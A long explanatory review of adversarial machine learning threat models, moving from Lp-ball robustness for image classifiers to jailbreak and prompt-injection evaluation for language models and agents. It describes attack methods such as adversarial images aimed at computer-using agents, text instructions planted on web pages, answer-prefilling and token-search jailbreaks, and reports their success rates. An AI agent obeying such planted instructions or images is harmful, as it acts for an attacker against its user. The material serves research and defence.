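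Query limits don't stop skilled attackers either, as a public competition showed in 2021. Contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Four teams succeeded on every page with every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped only the last team.

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on their knowledge of web page code. They made their last submission on day 42, the end of the contest, while the third-place contestant finished on day 12. A query limit therefore pushes attackers towards methods that take more time and skill, which may be enough to deter a spammer who needs to make a profit.

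### When a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) suggests further protections that do not depend on a robust model. A service can require a credit card from anyone who submits inputs. It can retrain its model every few months, which may stop attacks prepared against the old version from working. It can also have people carefully label a random sample of past inputs, which gives a rough upper limit on how many were attacks.

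To judge when robust training is worthwhile, they use a break-even calculation much like Goodfellow's, with p again the share of inputs that are attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model is the better choice only when

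z < p × A.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. A bank can often recover a loan that it approved in error, but perhaps not one that a fraudster has already moved abroad. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

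z < k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p).

For k = 10, the robust model may lose up to 8.7 points instead of 0.95. If account checks and bans then cut the share of attacks from 1% to 0.1%, the limit drops to about 0.94 points. A robust model therefore benefits a company more when the other protections around the model are weak.

The calculation favours robust models because it assumes that attacks cause them no more errors than ordinary inputs do. It also leaves out the cost of training them, which Raff and colleagues add in a further step. They conclude that most companies should concentrate on accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they still rate attacks that cause misclassification as realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. In a 2025 version of the paper, they add that researchers lack ready-made benchmarks for studying attacks on a whole system.

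Raff and colleagues also identify situations in which a company does need a robust model. One is after a break-in, when a thief may have a copy of the model or its training data. Another is when customers install the product on their own computers. The antivirus program Cylance, for example, contained a list of trusted files. Researchers extracted the list, copied text from it into malicious programs, and found that Cylance then treated the programs as harmless. The company couldn't ban an account or limit queries, because anyone who bought the product had a copy to experiment with. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies here.

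Yet this attacker added text to a file and had no reason to keep the addition small. The case shows that some companies need models that resist manipulation, but a model that resisted only small changes would not have been enough.

### Images aimed at models that act for a user

The strongest case for robustness to small changes comes from computer-using agents, a newer kind of system built on vision-language models. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. The agent uses the model to look at a computer's screen, then click and type on a person's behalf. An attacker could post an altered picture on a web page and wait for an agent to visit. In principle, the gradient search that makes a classifier mislabel an image can also make a vision-language model more likely to produce particular text, such as a command to open a certain link.

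Several of the earlier objections don't apply to this attack. The user may be looking at the same screen, so a strange-looking picture could give the attack away. The victim is a visitor to the website, and the website's account checks don't protect visitors. One picture can reach many agents, so the attacker doesn't need to prepare a new one for each. Because some developers publish their models' parameters, an attacker can run the search on a private copy without querying the victim.

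In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues discussed a close forerunner, in which a recording gives a voice assistant a command without the owner noticing. Researchers had already done this with garbled noises that people couldn't understand, and with recordings 99% similar to clean audio. Gilmer and colleagues asked how much less suspicious a listener would find the second kind than a brief burst of noise, and thought it would depend on the surroundings. They also noted that the attack fails if the assistant confirms the command aloud. An agent that asks its user before it spends money or sends a message would offer similar protection.

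Even in this case, the change seldom has to be invisible. The user has usually never seen the original picture, so the altered one only has to look unremarkable, which is the non-suspicious constraint again. The attacker can also choose the picture, and might pick a grainy photograph or a busy pattern in which people would overlook a fairly strong change. A budget of 8/255 or 16/255 is a simple way for an experimenter to keep a picture looking ordinary, but it isn't a limit the attacker faces.

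An attacker would have to make an altered image nearly indistinguishable from the original if someone could compare the two. The attacker might want to replace a company's logo on its own website, or a product photograph that a marketplace had already approved and checked for changes. These targets are plausible, but they make up only a small part of the web.

The attacker may also be able to do something easier: write the instruction on the page in words. As long as agents obey text they come across while working, a model that resists small perturbations would do little to hinder the attacker. If developers teach their agents to ignore such text, altered images could become the easiest attack left, and robustness to small perturbations would then matter for security. It would matter most while a person is watching the screen, because when an agent works unattended, nobody is there to find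 an image suspicious and the attacker can use any image.

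## The case for Lp robustness as a proxy problem

The best-known defenders of the Lp ball accept most of the criticism. Goodfellow told an audience in 2018 that norm balls were a toy game, irrelevant to most practical purposes, and that real attacks would not stay inside them. He still recommended the game for basic research because it is clearly defined and very hard for the defender to win. He called norm balls the "drosophila" of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to work with.

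On this view, robustness in the ball is a proxy problem, which researchers study in the hope that its solutions carry over to a problem they cannot measure directly. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy expected in 2014 that this toy problem would be easy to evaluate and hoped that its solution would generalise. Goodfellow had imagined a simple solution, perhaps Bayesian deep networks, which use a range of plausible parameter values instead of one fixed set. A general fix of this kind would do well on images whether or not researchers could infer their labels from the ball.

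### Worst-case reliability

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study defences, and only one of them, protecting a system from attackers, concerns security. Another is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this gap on many benchmarks, where models match people on ordinary inputs but a small perturbation can reduce a model's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

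The remaining reason is worst-case reliability. If a system fails one time in a billion, a tester who tries a million random conditions has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Random testing can therefore hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an attacker who searches for failures can.

The linear classifier used earlier to explain why tiny changes add up shows how much more the worst change can do than a random one. At a budget of 8/255, a random change typically shifted its score by 0.17, while the worst change shifted it by 9.6. If an image's score is 1 above the point where the label flips, a random change has to be almost six standard deviations from average to flip the label, which happens about once in 200 million tries. A million random tests would have about a 0.5% chance of finding such a change, but the fast gradient sign method finds one in a single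 step.

If the worst change in the ball cannot flip the label, no random change in the ball can either. However, this guarantee covers only random changes that stay in the ball. Faint sensor noise may stay inside, but a slight movement of the camera can put the image far outside it. A good score at 8/255 therefore does not limit how often a car's vision system will fail on the road.

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2025) objects that training against the worst case is overly conservative. He proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires the model to be right with high probability over the permitted changes instead of under every one. The linear classifier would easily pass such a test, but whether it should pass depends on its use. A service that handled a billion equally noisy images a day would still make four or five of these errors, which may be tolerable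 for a photo album. The rarity of the errors offers no protection against an attacker who can follow the gradient to find them.

### The inclusion argument

Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness in the ball does not imply robustness in more realistic threat models. But they think a model that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail in those threat models too.

The argument compares two sets. Let B be the ball around an image, and let C be all the images that preserve its content. If every image in B is also in C, an attacker who may use anything in C can use anything in B. Therefore

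accuracy under the worst content-preserving change ≤ accuracy under the worst change in the ball.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. If the ball preserves content, the model's accuracy against an attacker who may make any content-preserving change cannot be higher than that, and it may be much lower. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 89% accuracy in its ball, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Borji thinks the ball has misled the field, and he would define an adversarial example as any change that keeps the true label and fools the model. He notes that this definition includes the small-ball version.

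The inequality fails if some images in the ball no longer show what the original showed. Gilmer and colleagues call changes that nobody can detect "axiomatically content-preserving", but the standard budgets also allow changes that people can see. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that changes within the MNIST budget of 0.3 can turn some digits into other digits, though they still call robustness in the ball a useful benchmark task.

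The argument still works if we count only the failures on images that have kept their label. The human study of CIFAR-10 by Bartoldson and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Their model failed on 2,629 of 10,000 images, and the panel judged 727 of the attacked versions invalid, which leaves 1,902 valid failures. Even if the model got credit for all 727 invalid images, its accuracy against the freer attacker could not exceed about 81% at this budget, which is a weaker bound than the original 73.71% but still a bound.

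The inequality assumes that the two attackers differ only in the changes they may make. Real attackers usually also know less about the model, and they may not control the exact pixel values it receives. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that accuracy against a white-box attacker is a conservative estimate of accuracy against less informed ones. Because real attackers can make a wider range of changes but usually have less knowledge of the model, accuracy under real attacks could be higher or lower than the benchmark figure.

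A model that fails on valid images in the Lp ball is unreliable in the worst case, whatever its purpose. But a system that contains it can still be secure if it has other protections, such as account bans and human review.

### How easy the problem is to evaluate

A successful attack is easy to check, because one only has to confirm that the altered image lies in the ball and that the model gives it a different label from the original. Showing that no such image exists is much harder. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings. This means nobody knows a method that is efficient for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

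The units inside a network are one source of this difficulty. A common kind outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs on unchanged. As long as no unit's input changes sign, the network is linear and the worst change is easy to compute. But changes within the ball can flip the signs of some units' inputs. If 50 units can each have either sign, there may be 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) combinations to check, and real networks have many thousands of units.

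Researchers therefore relied on attacks, often weak ones. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 broken defences from three papers, including one by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018. Gradient masking was a frequent cause.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction for changing the image. But raising a pixel from 0.53 to 0.56 changes its rounded value to 0.6, and enough changes like this can still flip the label. The attacker can get around the defence by classifying the rounded image but computing the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. If the defence alters each image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations.

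Schwinn and colleagues report that a few principles of this kind were enough to break most defences. By their count, tailored attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning venues. This count overlaps with the 18. The standard procedures that exposed a defence's weaknesses often already existed when the defence was published.

In their 2019 guide, written in response to these failures, Carlini and colleagues ask inventors of a defence to try as hard as they can to break it with attacks designed for it. Running existing attacks, even strong ones, with default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

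A year later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses. It has no settings to tune, so researchers cannot accidentally weaken it by, for example, choosing a bad step size. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes it as a common choice for reliable comparisons. But AutoAttack is a fixed test, and the 2019 guide requires attacks to be adapted to each new defence. AutoAttack works best as a minimum standard, because a defence that passes it may still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

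Evaluation was much harder than the 2014 proposal had assumed, and researchers made false claims for about six years before they had a dependable routine for ordinary defences. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues did not expect the difficulty to go away completely. They suggested instead measuring accuracy on some kinds of content-preserving change that had been kept out of training. This requires no search for the worst case, so the result is easier to trust, but it gives up the main benefit of using an attacker, which is finding rare failures.

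### Why the problem remains unsolved

If researchers had been able to solve Lp robustness in a few months, it would have been a poor guide to a harder problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, still list it as largely unsolved, although the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017. Some of the remaining errors probably come from images in the ball that no longer fit their original label.

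Goodfellow's main reason for treating Lp robustness as a useful proxy problem is that the defender moves first. In the benchmark, the defender has to commit to a model before the attacker studies it, so the defence must resist methods that nobody has thought of yet. If the attacker has to choose a method first, the defender can train on examples of it and usually wins. This is how networks learned to read the distorted text in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The designers had committed to their puzzles, and the people trying to read them could adapt.

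It may also be hard to keep errors away from ordinary inputs. Gilmer and others studied an artificial task in which a model must tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. They proved that if a model has even a tiny error rate, some of its errors must lie close to typical points. Trained networks were already nearly as robust in L2 as their error rates allowed, so making them much more robust would require far fewer ordinary errors. Nobody has established an equally tight relation for photographs, and it might not hold for them.

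Borji suspects that current networks may be unable to solve the problem of adversarial examples because of how they are designed. They share the same basic components and tend to rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. He would add rotations, blur, shadows and other visible changes to the task, since a wider range of changes would rule out more of the unsuitable designs. This is one researcher's opinion, and he offers no new type of network that succeeds. But if he is right, ten years of improving the same designs on a narrow task may have delayed the search for better ones.

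### What carried over

The most widely useful result of Lp research has been a method for testing claims of robustness. Researchers now state a threat model, assume the attacker knows the defence, and design attacks to defeat it. This method does not depend on Lp norms, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies the same reasoning to text. Even failed defences contributed, because researchers had to develop stronger attacks to show that those defences did not work.

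Adversarial training has also been useful beyond Lp robustness. It works with any set of changes where researchers can search for adversarial examples, and they have used it with rotations and with balls defined by perceptual distance. *Does Order Matter* calls it the most widely used defence. A variant called virtual adversarial training helps models learn from unlabelled images by penalising them when a small change alters their prediction, which doesn't require the correct label. Goodfellow cites a thorough 2018 comparison of methods for learning from partly labelled data in which this variant did best. He also notes that the first adversarial training, in 2014, improved accuracy on ordinary test images, although the strongest later defences usually reduced it.

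Certification has spread from classifiers to models that predict quantities or choose actions. One method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any network. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share and p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, then no change shorter than

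r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in L2 can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, slightly more than the RobustBench budget of 0.5. Because the shares are estimates from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn users not to read too much into such guarantees. A certified label can still be wrong, as it often was on the redrawn MNIST digits, and if an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may guarantee the wrong label. In the example above, a classifier that returned the same label for every image, with a share of 75%, would receive a certificate of radius 0.34 every time. Seeing the certificates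 can also make it easier for an attacker to find adversarial examples, because they show where not to look. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

It is less clear whether robust models use features closer to the ones people use. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez, who trained models with a penalty on large gradients with respect to the image. The penalty made the models more robust to adversarial examples generated on other models and made the gradients easier to interpret as explanations of a prediction. But a gradient penalty differs from adversarial training, and an interpretable gradient doesn't prove that a model uses the features people use.

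The labelling studies have mixed results. On about 280 attacked CIFAR-10 images, a highly robust model made the same mistake as most of the human raters, which suggests it had learned some of the features people use. On the redrawn MNIST digits, robust models agreed with people less often than an undefended model did. Robust training may bring a model closer to human perception or move it further away, depending on the dataset or the perturbation budget.

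### Optimising the metric directly

Robustness itself has carried over poorly to other kinds of change. An ImageNet model trained against L-infinity perturbations kept only 0.5% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among five kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues say this is because the best solutions to the Lp problem essentially optimise the metric directly. Goodfellow agreed, and titled his slide on the subject "Disappointing outcome of toy game".

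Adversarial training is the obvious example, since it trains the model on the same kind of attack that researchers later use to test it. Another is TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever a change within the ball alters the model's predictions. It won a robustness contest in 2018, beating the runner-up by 11.41% in average L2 distance.

A model that does well in an Lp ball without training on perturbations from it has probably learned something general about what the images contain, which is what the score was supposed to show. But a model trained on those perturbations can do well by learning tricks that work only inside the ball, such as the brightness thresholds that protect MNIST networks against perturbations up to 0.3 and fail against slightly larger ones.

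Goodfellow's answer was to look for indirect methods, which make a model more robust without training it on attacks. In 2018 he listed three:

- Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability.
- Logit squeezing penalises large class scores.
- The non-adversarial form of logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two ordinary images.

He thought such methods were the most likely to work outside the ball. Later that year, Marius Mosbach and colleagues reported that logit squeezing and non-adversarial logit pairing mostly made the gradient search harder without making the model robust. Carlini and colleagues cite that paper among the studies that exposed faulty evaluations. Looking for an indirect method was still a reasonable response to the criticism.

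Defenders can also reply that the failure to carry over was a discovery. Researchers could establish it only because the original claims named a norm and a budget, which let them check exactly where the robustness stopped. Rando and colleagues likewise favour well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, because they think success on vaguer problems is unlikely without them.

Schwinn and colleagues make a similar case. They acknowledge the main objection, which is that models with strong results in the Lp ball may fail when the colours change, the weather turns bad or someone adds a sticker, and that progress on a simplified task can create a false sense of security. They propose the simplified tasks as a complement to work on real threats, so that not every paper has to address the whole problem.

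But researchers learn less from Lp-ball tests as models improve. If an undefended model scores 0%, then by the inclusion argument it will also fail against any equally well-informed attacker with more freedom. If a model scores 75%, the argument implies only that its accuracy against such an attacker is at most 75%, and researchers need other tests to find out whether it is 70% or zero. The MNIST network had reached this stage by 2018.

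Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers who want to keep working on small perturbations should present the results as contributions to machine learning and drop the claims about security. They wrote that an error an optimiser finds is still an error and worth removing if possible. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such basic research might later help with security.

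## The Lp ball as a precedent for threat models in AI safety

Many researchers have moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. Jailbreak researchers have not agreed on a limit to what the attacker may write, and some have looked back at the Lp ball to decide whether there should be one.

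### What jailbreak tests lack

In a position paper first released in 2025, Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks within an Lp ball. They warn that another decade of research may produce little meaningful progress. Two of the four researchers who wrote the paper, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, did much of the earlier work on images.

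The image benchmark has a fixed perturbation budget and a clear criterion for success, a wrong label. In a jailbreak test, the attacker can usually write anything, and success means the model produced "harmful" text, but "harmful" has no formal definition.

Rando and colleagues explain why nobody transferred the Lp ball to text. The right label for an image depends on the image, so researchers needed to limit changes to ensure that a picture of a cat still showed a cat. A chatbot, however, should refuse to help build a weapon however the user words the request. No particular wording is a natural centre for a ball.

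Text has no agreed measure of a small change either. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may keep the meaning even if it changes every word. Schwinn and colleagues note that neither Lp norms nor edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, captures meaning.

Without an Lp ball, researchers also lose a way to check their attacks. An attack on an image model with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed, so a failure shows that the attack is faulty, as it did in the DEEPSEC results. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often fail even without a perturbation limit, although people can break the models with considerable effort. A low success rate may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

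Attacks on language models are hard to search for because the models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace one token with another. Rando and colleagues say that this makes the search inefficient and close to random, and that human experts still found the strongest attacks on language models. Algorithms had long outperformed people at finding attacks on image models.

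Some researchers let the attacker retrain the model. This threat model would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to give wrong labels. But someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a language model with published parameters has a reason to retrain it, and may not mind if it gets worse at everything else.

### A ball around the model's internal values

One response is to apply the Lp ball to a language model's internal values instead of its input. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the lists through many layers, each of which computes new numbers. These internal values, known as hidden or latent representations, vary continuously, so an attacker with access to them can follow a gradient.

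Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part f and a later part g, and perturb the values that pass between them:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

This is the training problem of Mądry and colleagues with δ added to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. But Casper and colleagues use the ball only for training. They want the model to withstand failures that nobody has found yet, and they state that they are not defending against an attacker who can reach the hidden layers.

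The inclusion argument for the pixel ball doesn't apply to the latent ball, because some hidden states cannot result from any input, whereas an attacker who controls the pixels can submit any valid image in the pixel ball. A model that fails in the latent ball might therefore be safe against every real prompt. It is also possible that a model withstands the whole latent ball but fails when a prompt produces a hidden state outside it.

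*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training helps against actual jailbreaks. The perturbations pushed the model towards a harmful answer, while training taught it to refuse anyway. The method perturbed four layers, each with its own L2 budget, and added similar training on the embeddings. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the openly released Llama 3 8B.

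| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
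| Many examples in a long prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of these attacks acts directly on the hidden layers, so robustness carried over from the ball to other kinds of attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. However, the last column combines two methods, so it does not show how much the latent perturbations contributed. The researchers also found working jailbreaks by hand, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

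Casper and colleagues had mixed results on other tasks. They compared methods by the area under a curve that plots robustness against ordinary performance. Against 18 unfamiliar kinds of image attack, latent training improved this area 68% more than training on pixel perturbations. Lp training on pixels usually made the ImageNet model less robust to these attacks. For a model that detects descriptions of injuries in text, latent training beat embedding-space training by only 1.1% on human-written attacks.

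The latent ball is less useful as a measure because people can't interpret its radius. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their budgets by trying different values. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes latent training with an L2 budget of 6.0 at the embedding and three later layers. Anyone can see how much an 8/255 perturbation changes an image, but 6.0 units in a hidden layer correspond to no particular change in a prompt. The same budget could also be a large change in one model and a small one in another. Researchers still use latent adversarial training, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) again defines it as a worst case over a neighbourhood in hidden space.

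### A limit on unnatural text

Automated searches for jailbreaks often produce prompts that end in gibberish. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how unusual a prompt may be, rather than how far it may be from an original prompt.

They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens of text and code. From these counts they estimated P, the probability that the second token of a pair follows the first. They then scored every stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven neighbouring pairs, by its perplexity:

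perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

Rarer pairs give a higher perplexity. A prompt is permitted if every stretch has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. If six of the pairs in a stretch each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the stretch passes. Replacing one of the six with another one-in-a-billion pair raises the perplexity to about 51,800, and the stretch fails.

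Boreiko and colleagues tried five attacks on ten openly released models, using 300 harmful requests. The limit blocked nearly all prompts from the two attacks that search over individual tokens. But when they redesigned the attacks to respect the limit, the strongest one succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the limit. Attacks originally designed to produce fluent text had average success rates between 10% and 19% under the same limit. As with image defences, testing only existing attacks would have made the limit look much more effective than it was.

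This limit has two advantages over the Lp ball. A company can enforce it, because computing perplexity requires only the prompt, whereas checking an Lp bound requires the original image, which the user of an image classifier rarely has. The inclusion argument also works, since an unrestricted attacker could send any prompt the limit permits.

When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the threshold to let through only 95% of ordinary text, the strongest attack had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on one model. But a service that rejected one ordinary message in twenty would annoy its users. The looser threshold rejected only 0.3% of the test requests in English, but 29% of their German translations and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, because the text collection was officially English only.

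Unusual wording is also a poor guide to danger. A person can write a persuasive, manipulative request in normal sentences that stay within the limit. A string of common pairs can pass even if it makes no sense as a whole, because the score ignores longer-range order. The threat model also covers only a single message, so it leaves out attackers who work towards their goal over a conversation.

### Failure defined by harm

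Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set no distance limit in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted to avoid even a single catastrophic failure. Their language model had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt without injuring any character, and an injury served as a mild stand-in for catastrophe.

A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed continuation and rejected risky ones. Attackers could write any excerpt and continuation, and they succeeded if the classifier accepted a continuation that human readers judged to contain an injury. Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on successful attacks that contractors wrote by hand, on automatic paraphrases of them, and on attacks that contractors made with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

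This training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. Of 100,033 story excerpts with continuations not designed as attacks, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after the training. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, which mattered little here because the story model could generate another.

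The average time it takes to find a failure is hard to compare between studies because it depends on who is attacking. The contractors tended to find borderline injuries, while the researchers used the same tool with different tricks and found more blatant ones. An average of 26 minutes is also not much protection against a determined attacker, who could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day at that rate.

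Later jailbreak research also defines success by the harmful result. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes an attacker who wants to obtain content that violates safety policies, with little effort and using methods that work across many prompts and models. The attacker may have full access to the model's parameters or see only its outputs. There is no distance limit.

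Even so, the survey does not allow the attacker to retrain the model or write the start of its answer. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, writing the start of the answer was the most successful attack on the original Llama 3 model, with a 48.8% success rate. Researchers who drop the distance limit still have to decide what the attacker may do, and that decision can change the results as much as the choice of norm does for images.

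### The need for a judge

Inside an Lp ball, researchers could reuse the original image's label for a perturbed image. When a test defines failure by harm, either people or another language model, known as a judge, must read the model's answers to decide whether it failed.

Boreiko and colleagues observe that a perfect judge of jailbreaks would solve the problem, since a developer could use it to block every harmful answer. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that a distance between images that was always consistent with human labels would similarly yield a perfect classifier.

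Imperfect judges can distort results, especially for strong defences. Two of Boreiko's team labelled 2,000 answers by hand and compared several judges with these labels. The judge they had used in their main experiments agreed with them 92% of the time. It missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of the unsuccessful ones. If those error rates hold elsewhere and an attack truly succeeds s% of the time, the judge will report

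0.82 × s + 0.04 × (100 − s) percent.

The judge reports a success rate of about 66% when the true rate is 80%, and about 4.8% when the true rate is 1%. In the second case, more than four-fifths of the reported successes are false, so eliminating all the real ones would lower the reported rate only to 4%.

Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar problem with a different judge. After reading some of the answers, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the judge counted as successful might have been false positives, so the low percentages in their table may still be too high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that language-model judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness.

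A defence can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge. Rando and colleagues give the example of a filter similar to the judge, which removes exactly the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. Its score may be nearly perfect even if it lets through every harmful answer the judge misses.

Human judges are better but don't fully solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues expect people to disagree about what is harmful, because that depends on context, culture and personal values. Rando and colleagues add that people without expertise may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

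Researchers can evaluate some attacks on language models without a judge. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, researchers can check whether it did. This is as easy to verify as a wrong image label, even though the attacker can still write anything. Defining harm and limiting the attacker's inputs are therefore separate problems, and researchers can sometimes solve one without the other.

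### Whether language models need a toy problem

Rando and colleagues think that to gain scientific understanding, researchers should study precisely defined sub-problems, as the field did with the Lp ball. When the aim is to expose a real vulnerability, they accept vaguer definitions as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. They want each paper to state its aim so that reviewers can judge it accordingly.

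Schwinn and colleagues propose a sub-problem that would make it possible again to check how well attacks work. A developer trains a model to reveal a password only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Since the developer knows that a working prompt exists, any unsuccessful attack must have failed to find it. Scoring an attack also requires no judgment, because the output either contains the password or doesn't. But the test measures only how well an attack searches, and a model that never reveals the password might still give harmful advice.

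A narrow task of this kind can also distract researchers from what real attackers do, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. They cite findings that simple rewordings of harmful requests got past most leading models. People found these weaknesses, which automated attacks had missed. Researchers could have made years of progress on a benchmark limited to strings of tokens at the end of a prompt without discovering the problem.

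In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that simplified problems help researchers make progress, but warned against focusing too heavily on any one of them.

Boreiko and colleagues say that agreement on the Lp ball led to significant progress in computer vision but "stymied" work on threat models based on properties of the input. One of them, Matthias Hein, had helped create AutoAttack, which made the ball a more reliable benchmark. They still wanted a common limit on attacks against language models, and chose one that does not depend on an original input.

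Rando and colleagues also consider the view that jailbreak researchers were right to skip toy problems. Researchers could have limited attackers to a fixed-length prefix or a few changes to a sentence, but they mostly studied attackers without such limits. On this view, their results are messy because they are working on the real problem. Preventing jailbreaks might even be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say.

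They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the worst attacks. Without an equivalent of the Lp ball to provide a common test, it is hard to settle how much has changed. Some of this difficulty would remain under any rules, because text is harder to search and harm is harder to judge.

The image results suggest that several precise tests are better than one, since a leaderboard for the L-infinity ball alone doesn't show how badly a model does against other kinds of change. For language models, the equivalent would be testing the same defence against token searches, fluent rewriting and longer conversations, and keeping some kinds of attack out of its training. Schwinn and colleagues similarly propose measuring each kind of harm separately and adding new benchmarks over time.
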